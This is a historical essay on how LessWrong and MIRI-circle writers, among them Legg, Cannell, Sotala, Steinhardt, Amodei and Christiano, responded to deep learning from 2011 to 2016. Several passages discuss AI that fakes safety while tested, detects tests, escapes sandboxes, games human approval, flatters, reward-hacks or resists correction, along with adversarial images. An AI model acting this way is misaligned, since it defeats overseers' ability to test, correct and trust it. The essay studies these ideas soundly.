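Legg had given LessWrong an interview in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded. Alexander Kruel began asking AI researchers about risk the same year, in the series listed in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* called Legg's interview revealing and very candid about the dangers. TIME later reported that in the interview he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 percent.

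At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. The date with even odds lies between the peak and the mean, at about 2027, so the two forecasts nearly agree. Both are much earlier than the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave. Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed. LessWrong readers who looked him up could therefore find a definite prediction, from someone helping to build learning systems, that such systems would soon become much more general.

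In January 2014, LessWrong users were more interested in the ethics board. DeepMind had reportedly pushed Google to set up the board, which would make rules about how Google could use the technology. *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog site, took the board as a hint that the rest of society should think harder about the law and ethics of AI. A machine learning researcher told the news site Re/code that such boards smacked of "self-aggrandizement", since AI was nowhere near advanced enough to require them. A LessWrong reader answered that AI systems already flew armed drones and planes.

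The second thread began with a Huffington Post article about the board. The reader who posted it thought this was the most prominent publication yet to link to LessWrong, and was pleased that Legg, Tallinn and others had apparently used the sale to draw Google's leaders' attention to friendly AI. Others noted that a blog connected to *The New York Times* had linked to Legg's interview and that *The Economist* had covered the story. Some doubted the board would matter. One reader thought Google's lawyers would make any agreement hard to enforce, and another thought Sergey Brin cared more about ethics than Page did but was busy with other projects.

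Someone asked Legg for a follow-up interview, but he replied that DeepMind wasn't talking to the media. The person posted the five questions anyway, none of which was about DeepMind's methods. They had planned to ask whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed, what he could say about the ethics board, how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI, whether Google would create an AGI, and whether he had any comments for LessWrong.

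LessWrong readers had reasons to concentrate on people and institutions. They had little influence over the design of neural networks, but some of them knew people who did. According to one comment, FHI had already talked to DeepMind about safety standards. But the two threads contained very little about what DeepMind's programs could do or how fast they were improving, and readers needed some idea of both to judge how urgent those talks were.

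### The reading group on *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online reading course on Bostrom's book, began in September 2014. In its first week, it linked to demonstrations of simulated evolution, face detection and a neural network recognising images, but didn't mention deep learning.

Some comments discussed Bostrom's opening fable, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as a helper and most of them put off working out how to tame it. One reader thought the sparrows should raise many young owls, experiment on them and kill them before they grew too big. The reader compared studying owl control without an owl to studying zoology without animals. Others replied that people did useful research on quantum computing without quantum computers, and that Alan Turing had learned a lot about computers before any existed.

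Nobody in this exchange asked whether any existing AI system could be used to practice controlling more advanced ones. DQN was a reasonable candidate, at least for studying how a system trained on a score behaves when the score is a poor measure of what people want.

Another reader suggested building the first AGIs from chips with fixed circuits and no network connection, so that they couldn't rewrite their own code. This reader was picturing a program that edits itself, as in MIRI's work on tiling agents, but DQN couldn't edit its own code.

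Deep learning came up directly in the third week, in KatjaGrace's thread of 30 September. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that the section on AI in Bostrom's second chapter was very short and said little about particular routes to superintelligence. He said he would have mentioned deep learning and the hypothesis that the neocortex uses one learning algorithm. He also suggested the Arcade Learning Environment, the software through which DQN played its Atari games, as a test for increasingly general programs. A year earlier, he had written two sentences about deep learning in his post on transparency.

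Paul Christiano replied that Bostrom might have left out such topics because current experiments are a poor basis for forecasts. He added that if so, people might not see the end coming "until we are there". He was most interested in whether deep learning, and similar methods of gradual improvement, could "go all the way with relatively modest theoretical insight". He said the general consensus seemed to be "probably not", but he didn't endorse that answer, and the evidence he gave supported the opposite view. Deep learning in 2014 used few theoretical insights that researchers had lacked in 1999, yet it worked far better, and computer game-playing had improved in much the same way.

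Christiano didn't say whose consensus he meant, so his comment doesn't establish what people at LessWrong or MIRI generally thought. But it shows that in 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo, a researcher who had worked with MIRI since its first workshop considered deep learning a possible route to AGI. The success of neural networks since then has made his question look like the right one to ask, though the answer depends on what counts as a modest insight.

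Muehlhauser's comment and Christiano's reply each scored 4, and only two other people joined in. One pointed out that many real activities could be turned into games with a score, and wondered what deep learning could do with better robots. The other described how Jeff Hawkins's theory of the neocortex had changed how he thought about his own mind. The highest-scoring comments in the thread, at 14 each, were about simulated evolution and whether technology advances smoothly or in jumps.

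In a longer exchange, KatjaGrace asked why Bostrom thought that a self-improving AI on an ordinary computer was conceivable in the near future, but brain emulation was not. One reader answered that AI needed only a theoretical breakthrough, whereas emulation needed machines that people would first have to design and build. The user kgalias asked why everyone assumed that AI needed a clever insight rather than "a long engineering time and commitment of resources". Someone replied that a desktop computer could probably run a well-designed AGI, so finding the design would take one insight or many. In the end kgalias agreed that AI might come sooner by luck, but still expected it to take longer than emulation on average.

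kgalias's question has mostly proved justified. Progress in neural networks took new ideas, but also a great deal of engineering, data and hardware, and no one has written an AGI on a home computer. Readers who thought AGI would come from a single insight had less reason to follow the gradual fall in error rates on ImageNet. They could also accept everything Bostrom said about the danger without looking closely at the methods that were improving.

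In another comment, which scored 7, Christiano explained why people might not notice how far AI had come. With most technologies, he wrote, people expect to build a machine that almost works, and to understand why, before they build one that succeeds. But it might be very hard to understand what a nearly human-level intelligence was doing, even for someone who had built it and could watch it think. His concern was similar to Muehlhauser's worry about transparency, but it was about the warning people would get rather than whether they could trust the result.

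One reader thought some of this shouldn't be public. After Christiano suggested that simulated evolution might take far less computing power than Bostrom had estimated, the reader called his comment an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. Another replied that people who worked on evolutionary methods held whole conferences, so staying silent would only remove people concerned about safety from the conversation. The warning scored 2 and the reply 5. Such caution may explain a few gaps in the record, but it is a poor explanation for silence about deep learning, which newspapers were already covering.

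### The *Nature* paper

Kumaran and Hassabis announced the second Atari paper on 25 February 2015, and a LessWrong reader had posted a link to it by the next morning. One commenter called the program an "impressive first step towards AGI" and a greater achievement than Deep Blue, which could play only chess. The commenter wanted to see a network learn a game on one map and then play it on others without retraining, which they thought would be a lot harder. In *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI*, Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher behind OpenCog, called the program "good solid work" but not much of a breakthrough, because video games are very constrained.

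The LessWrong discussion soon turned to ImageNet. A Google team had just reported a top-5 error of 4.8 percent, below the usual human figure of 5.1. A reader explained that the human figure came from one person, who had practised on the categories for some time and still made silly mistakes, and guessed that 3 or 4 percent was closer to what people could do. Another objected that this estimate was purely hypothetical, since it assumed a group of people who never made such mistakes.

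The most technical exchange began with a reader who thought that people still trained deep networks one layer at a time because the error signal would otherwise fade as it passed back through the layers. This had been a real problem in older networks. They usually passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of that curve at every layer. The slope of the most common curve is never more than 1/4, so after eight layers the signal can shrink by a factor of 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet's units replaced negative totals with zero and left positive ones unchanged. The slope for a positive total is therefore exactly 1, which doesn't shrink the signal.

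Another reader explained most of this, credited Krizhevsky and his colleagues with the first large network to fix the problem, and dated the end of layer-by-layer training to 2012. So at least one person on LessWrong understood quite precisely why AlexNet mattered, while another knew the deep learning methods of the 2000s but had missed the change.

Readers also disagreed about how simple the new methods were. One was amazed that, after sixty years of work on vision and AI, a program of around 500 lines could beat people at a reasonable range of tasks. Others credited faster hardware and more data, because the learning algorithms had changed little since the 1980s. A sceptic warned that the methods were less simple than they looked, because researchers had to choose dozens of settings before training and a bad choice could ruin the result. Published papers seldom explained how researchers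 had chosen the values. The first reader counted about five main settings in DeepMind's code, but the sceptic's longer list included the number of layers and the size of each one.

One commenter had thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil was a fool for expecting cheap computing to lead to intelligent machines, but now wondered whether he might be right. The commenter expected the breakthrough to come from an anonymous hacker with a supercomputer at home rather than a large team with unlimited funds. The point about computing has held up much better than the prediction about the hacker, which was an odd conclusion to draw from a paper by a company that Google owned.

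The AlphaGo thread of January 2016 had more than six times as many comments as the *Nature* thread, though its score was only slightly higher. Bad timing may explain part of the difference. In the last week of February 2015, Yudkowsky was publishing the final chapters of his Harry Potter novel, and the discussion of a single chapter drew 508 comments. The first version of the Atari results was also already 14 months old, whereas AlphaGo had just beaten a professional at a game that many people had thought computers wouldn't master for years. By the end of January 2016, someone had posted about AI safety in the age of neural networks, a subject that hadn't come up in the discussion of the *Nature* paper.

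## Writers who started from learned systems, 2013 to 2015

A few people on LessWrong and around MIRI began with machines that learn from data. Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong regular and a critic of MIRI, took this approach furthest. In June 2015, four months after DeepMind's second Atari paper, he argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the human brain is a general learning system and that deep learning worked on similar principles. He concluded that AGI could be surprisingly close.

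### Cannell's theory of the brain

Cannell contrasted two views of the mind. According to the evolved modularity hypothesis, popularised by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the mind is a collection of specialised programs that each evolved for a job such as recognising faces or choosing mates. Cannell said that LessWrong's founding essays relied heavily on this view. He preferred the universal learning hypothesis, in which people learn almost all their mental skills, and genes supply the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits.

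Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify all the connections in a large brain. A worm with a few hundred neurons can have every connection written into its genome. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Evolution therefore has to build a large brain by repeating simple patterns. This limit rules out a genome that lists every connection, but it doesn't rule out inborn modules, since a short rule can produce a complicated structure. Cannell said these considerations were hard to quantify.

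Cannell had better evidence from experiments on rewired brains. Bostrom had cited such experiments on ferrets in 1997, and Cannell cited a study from 2000 in which the ferrets' hearing area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex. The animals could see with it, though less well than normal. He also cited research on people who learn to interpret signals from a device on the tongue, and on blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Brain scans published in 2011 showed that these blind people process the echoes mainly in what would normally be visual cortex.

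A general learner also needs something to decide which parts of the brain should work together. Cannell attributed this role to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In his simplified model, 100 brain modules have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible links, and a controller switches each one on or off. If every one of the controller's 10,000 inputs affects every switch, it needs 100 million connections. With 1,000 modules it would need a trillion, so a real controller would have to omit most of them. He wasn't sure that the brain routes signals this way.

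The rest of his evidence came from deep learning. Simple learning rules running on fast graphics processors had come to dominate the main tests in vision and speech, "and now even ATARI". He didn't name AlexNet or DQN in the post, but he discussed DeepMind's Atari program at length in the comments. He took the resemblance between some trained networks and the cortex as a sign that data shape a learner more than its original design does. In his view, a universal learner becomes a visual system if trained on images and "a little gamer agent" if trained on Atari.

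### The forecast

Cannell expected AGI around the time people could train networks with roughly the computing power of a brain. He thought recent progress supported the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that a superintelligence would owe its abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing resources, and little to new designs.

In the comments, Cannell estimated how much hardware would be needed. At full efficiency, the operations needed per second equal the number of copies of the network, times the updates per second, times the connections in each copy. A good graphics processor in 2015 could perform about a trillion operations per second, enough to run 100 copies of a network with a billion connections at 10 updates a second. A thousand processors could run 100 copies of a network with a trillion connections at the same rate. Cannell called that size "borderline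 plausible" for AGI. He thought 10 trillion connections and 100 updates a second were more realistic. Running 100 copies of that network would take 100,000 processors, more than any supercomputer had at the time.

He also roughly estimated the cost of research. About 100 people working for 40 years, each testing ten designs a year, would have tried 40,000 designs on the way to modern vision networks. He multiplied this by about 20 to get a million trial runs for AGI. If each run lasted ten simulated years and each simulated year took ten processor-years, the total would be 100 million processor-years, or $100 billion at $1,000 per processor-year.

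These figures came from multiplying guesses together, but they look good in 2026. Large models have trillions of weights, companies have built clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and the industry has spent far more than $100 billion. Cannell was also right that one general learning method would work for images, speech, text and games. He later said the best confirmation of his post was that AI systems began to match people once their training used about as much computation as a human brain uses while learning.

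He was less accurate about how the systems would be designed and trained. He expected brain-like designs that learned through something like a body in a virtual world. Language models learned mostly from text, and the transformer, their basic design, has no counterpart to the basal ganglia in his account. Their success doesn't settle how the brain works, since general learning could succeed in machines even if much of the brain is specialised from birth.

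### Training an AI in a simulated world

Cannell based his safety proposals on his view that training matters more than initial design. He thought that if nearly everything in an adult mind comes from experience, developers could influence an AI's character by controlling its experience. He proposed raising AIs in virtual worlds and watching how they behaved. The first worlds would have no computer technology. Designs that did well would move to more advanced worlds and finally to the real world.

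Cannell's proposal required that the AI not know it was in a simulation, and automatic monitors would save its thoughts to searchable logs. He still thought developers would have to solve value learning. He suggested studying how children acquire values and improving on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Elsewhere, he argued that infants are born with simple rewards that help them learn values from adults, rather than with adult values.

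This was a safety plan for neural networks, which MIRI's agenda of six months earlier did not have. It doesn't require anyone to write down human values or prove theorems about a trained network, but it depends on the AI behaving in the simulation as it would outside.

Readers noticed this problem, and one pointed out that people wonder whether they live in a simulation although nobody has told them so. Cannell replied that suspicion was harmless if the AI didn't know how to get out. He gave the example of the Gnostics, an ancient religious movement whose members suspected that the world was a kind of illusion but had no idea how to escape it. He argued that escape only had to be hard enough to give people time to judge the AI's morality.

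That answer deals with escape, but not with the possibility that an AI that suspects a test can pretend to be safe until the test is over. Today's models may be able to detect tests. Containment has also proved difficult, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. A critic had told Cannell that saying "safe sandbox" was much easier than building one that could withstand a superhuman intelligence.

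Another reader refused to trust any design in which the training of values was a black box. Cannell answered that brain-inspired AI was not inherently a black box, since developers would be able to "literally see the AGI's thoughts" in the logs. Someone asked how a neural network's logs could reveal whether it knew it was in a simulation, but Cannell didn't say how. Developers in 2026 can read some of their models' thinking, but not reliably.

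### Objections to the theory

The most persistent critic, who used the name V_V, thought Cannell had not explained why brains are so alike. The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces. If someone trains an artificial network several times from different random weights, its units specialise differently each time, and V_V argued that a general learner should show the same variety.

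Cannell replied that location could explain most of the pattern. On this account, the visual area becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and every other function has a best location given wiring length. Cannell added that damaged hardware loses what it has learned, and that many stroke patients relearn lost skills. V_V also mentioned newborn horses, which can walk and run within hours. Cannell attributed this to inborn circuits in the brainstem and said that animals with larger brains and longer lives rely more on learning.

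These answers weaken the strict version of modularity, but each allows for something inborn. Another reader said Cannell had at most refuted a "fundamentalist" form of the hypothesis, and that the brain might be flexible but have strong genetic tendencies. Cannell accepted that the brain was "certainly not a pure" universal learner. This was a considerable retreat from his post, which estimated that culture accounts for 99.999 percent of an adult mind.

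A reader asked whether sexual attraction was a product of culture too. Cannell suggested that genes supply a simple "seed", such as a crude face detector and a response to scent, which later attaches to the brain's learned, detailed model of people. The reader doubted that a seed could connect to the right part of a learned system. The role of genes matters for safety because, if human values depend on many such seeds, an AI could have the same experiences as a child and still grow up wanting different things.

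V_V complained more generally that people say the brain works like whatever AI technique is popular, then change their account a few years later when the fashion changes. V_V also objected that deep networks needed a dataset as big as ImageNet, or days of continuous play on Atari, whereas people learn from much less. Cannell said the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of practice at seeing and moving. The objection about data still has force, since language models are trained on far more text than any person could read.

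One dispute led to a test. A critic said that no machine learning system could efficiently learn functions that need many steps in sequence, such as parity, and saw no reason to think more computing power would help. The parity of a row of 0s and 1s is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. It is hard to learn from examples because changing any digit reverses the answer, so someone who knows all the digits but one knows nothing about the answer. But a person can work it out by reading along the row and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1.

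Another reader changed some sample code until a tiny network learned parity in a few minutes on a laptop. The reader admitted that finding working settings had taken trial and error, and that the network did little better than a brute-force search. DeepMind then published a paper in which a more sophisticated network learned parity. In response, the critic raised their estimate of how general neural networks were. Cannell also agreed that he had been too quick to call the Atari program an early universal learner, because it had no general memory.

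Readers also discussed images that fool vision networks. One reader explained that you can take any picture and adjust each pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the network's score for "baseball". If each change adds 0.001, changing 10,000 pixels raises the score by 10, though a person sees almost no difference. Cannell suggested that networks with some randomness might avoid the problem. Researchers later tried this, and attackers mostly got around it by averaging over the randomness.

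### How safe was safe enough

Cannell compared the AI that MIRI worried about to a wormhole. He wrote that someone who could build wormholes could assassinate world leaders, but that he didn't worry about it. He expected the first AGIs to start below human level and then reach it, with little danger of a sudden leap because computer chips were improving more slowly. When a reader warned that makeshift precautions could give people a false sense of security, Cannell answered that AGI "just needs to be as safe or safer than humans".

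That standard is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. He had calculated that $100 billion of research over five years would leave the world with hardware for about a million AGIs, and he pointed out that copies of one network share everything they learn. Unlike one person's bad motives, a fault in a network appears in every copy. When someone objected elsewhere that normal upbringing sometimes produces sociopaths, Cannell replied that civilisation survives them and that developers could test for such minds and avoid copying them, which again depends on tests that an AI can't fool.

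### Sotala on human-like concepts

Kaj Sotala, who had co-written MIRI's survey of responses to dangerous AGI, also applied research on the brain to AI safety. He announced his paper "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" on LessWrong in the post *My new paper*. An advanced AI may have to act on ideas such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define rigorously. Sotala reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, an AI with similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts.

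Some readers found it odd to speak of specifying a concept that can't be defined. In a comment under *My new paper*, Sotala explained that a rigorous definition would list the exact conditions under which something counts as an example, but that developers could instead specify a concept indirectly, by building a system able to learn it.

The abstract doesn't mention any AI program, and Sotala's argument doesn't require a neural network, but the most striking results of this kind came from neural networks. In 2013 researchers at Google published word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", though nobody had given the program a definition of a queen. In a toy version with one number for royalty and one for maleness,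 king is (1, 1), man is (0, 1) and woman is (0, 0), so the result is (1, 0), a royal who isn't male.

Sotala wrote about the idea again in April 2015 in *Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala 2015), which drew 45 comments. Cannell wrote the highest-rated comment and had a long exchange with Paul Christiano. Sotala received a $20,000 grant to study human-like concept learning. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* that he was particularly interested in deep learning for the project.

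Sotala's hope has largely come true in one respect. Language models use words such as "well-being" and "rights" much as people do, without anyone having defined them. He had listed possible obstacles, including the role of the body in human thought and the social nature of concepts, but text turned out to contain a good deal of information about both. However, a system that has the right concept doesn't necessarily act on it. Jacob Steinhardt had described this difficulty to Yudkowsky before Sotala's paper came out.

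### What Steinhardt and Amodei told MIRI

Steinhardt made the remark in the October 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. MIRI described him and the other two visitors, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, as members of the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They were outsiders to MIRI but belonged to the same wider circle. Steinhardt wrote the first summary of the disagreements and Yudkowsky wrote his own statements of his views, so neither relied on the other to describe his position fairly.

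In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei said that nobody built perceptual systems with safety in mind or understood exactly what happened inside them, but he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical methods were unlikely to reach human level.

They disagreed most sharply about whether good behaviour in the past is evidence of good behaviour later. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 draws from a barrel have gone well, the next has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, provided nothing about the barrel changes. But he argued that a machine that becomes superintelligent is in a new situation. It may have made people happy only because that was its one way of making them smile, and once it could produce smiles directly, it would no longer need to make them happy.

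Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the world perfectly well, but its programmers had misunderstood. They could see that it had recognised the last 1,000 cats, but they couldn't look inside to find out why. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent.

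Steinhardt's reply works for beliefs but not for goals because, as Yudkowsky said in the same conversation, reality doesn't "bite back" when goals are wrong. An AI that believes things fall upwards can correct itself when its predictions fail, but having the wrong goals doesn't make any prediction fail.

This led them to discuss which concepts an AI would learn. Yudkowsky argued that an AI learns a category without special help only if it needs the category to predict something. His counterexample was personhood, as in the question of whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman at the centre of a long court battle over her feeding tube, was still a person after severe brain damage. The three visitors thought an AI would learn this category without special help. Steinhardt said it would learn what people value in order to predict them, but that nothing would connect this knowledge to its actions.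 Yudkowsky expected it to learn the category of everything that makes people approve instead, including all the ways of fooling them.

Language models have given some support to both. To predict what people write, these models have to learn what people think about personhood, and they can discuss such cases well. But models trained on people's ratings also learn to flatter, which gets undeserved approval.

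Steinhardt and Amodei also thought someone could plausibly build a system that simply answered questions in English. Yudkowsky said a version with no goals might be possible, but would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Steinhardt and Amodei were right that machines would answer questions in fluent English, and chatbots now do this without anyone having built a Friendly AI. Steinhardt had pictured a program that translated each question into logic and probability and looked up the answer in a database. Chatbots instead predict text, and developers have since trained them to pursue long tasks, which makes them less like the goal-free system Yudkowsky thought would be difficult.

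Amodei suggested limiting how much an AI remembers between uses, to give it less opportunity to manipulate people over time. Yudkowsky answered that whatever caused the manipulation the first time would cause it again after a restart. This is a good objection for neural networks, because a chatbot that forgets a conversation still has the same weights in the next one.

The visitors were less accurate about transparency. They expected that examining the internal state of a question-answering system would not be too hard. Yudkowsky said that a program's internal state is often opaque at first and becomes partly transparent later, which describes the history of interpretability research quite well.

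### Steinhardt's essay of 2015

Steinhardt met with MIRI a second time in January 2014 to discuss research directions and how to communicate them, and MIRI (2014) published notes of the meeting. In the summer of 2015 he set out his own position in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He wrote as a doctoral student in machine learning and hoped other researchers would explain their views too.

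Steinhardt defined "advanced AI" as AI that performs more complex and general tasks than the systems of the day, and "highly capable AI" as AI that outperforms people in all or nearly all areas. Neither definition depends on whether the system is a neural network, and he named no particular program when he introduced them. He separated problems that ordinary engineering could handle from those that would need extraordinary engineering, and looked for research that could begin at once and also serve long-term goals. MIRI also wanted early progress but looked for it in mathematics.

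Steinhardt's approach fits a view he had expressed in 2013, after Muehlhauser compared AGI to autopilot software, which engineers design for safety from the start. Steinhardt thought that building safety in this way took the least technical work but required persuading every developer to do it, whereas more safety research would let people add it later. Laboratories in 2026 mostly add it later, training a network first to predict text and then to behave well. Steinhardt anticipated this order, though nobody yet knows whether adding safety later will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

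### Christiano on directing a trained system

Paul Christiano had closer ties to MIRI than the other writers who came to start from learned systems. In October 2013 he was still developing the mathematics of probability and logic that had come out of MIRI's first workshop. By late 2014, around when he asked LessWrong readers whether deep learning could lead to AGI, he was writing a series of posts about how people could direct such systems.

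In "The Steering Problem", he supposed that developers already had a machine with human-level abilities and asked how they could make it as useful as a person with the same abilities who wanted to help. "Approval-Directed Agents" describes one answer. The agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. A cleaning robot might predict an 8 for tidying the desk, a 2 for throwing out all the papers and a 0 for covering the camera that watches it. It would then tidy the desk, even though covering the camera might make later cleaning easier.

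The method suits neural networks because people can supply ratings as training data, though it doesn't depend on AlexNet, DQN or any other particular design. The agent also has no fixed goal that would give it a reason to resist correction, and an overseer who disapproves of resistance will give it a low rating. The method's main weakness is that the overseer must be able to tell good actions from bad ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) took up Christiano's 2015 point that alignment techniques have to keep working as systems become more intelligent.

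Of these writers' ideas, Christiano's are the closest to what developers later did. In 2017 he, Amodei, Shane Legg and others trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare short clips of their behaviour. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). Training on human ratings is now a standard step in making a chatbot. It still has the weakness that a model can learn to produce answers that people rate highly but cannot check.

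The people in these conversations increasingly worked on neural networks themselves. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) lists Amodei as a research scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and lists him and Steinhardt as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

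In June 2016, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Less than three years earlier, Amodei and Steinhardt had found Yudkowsky's smile-producing machine implausible.
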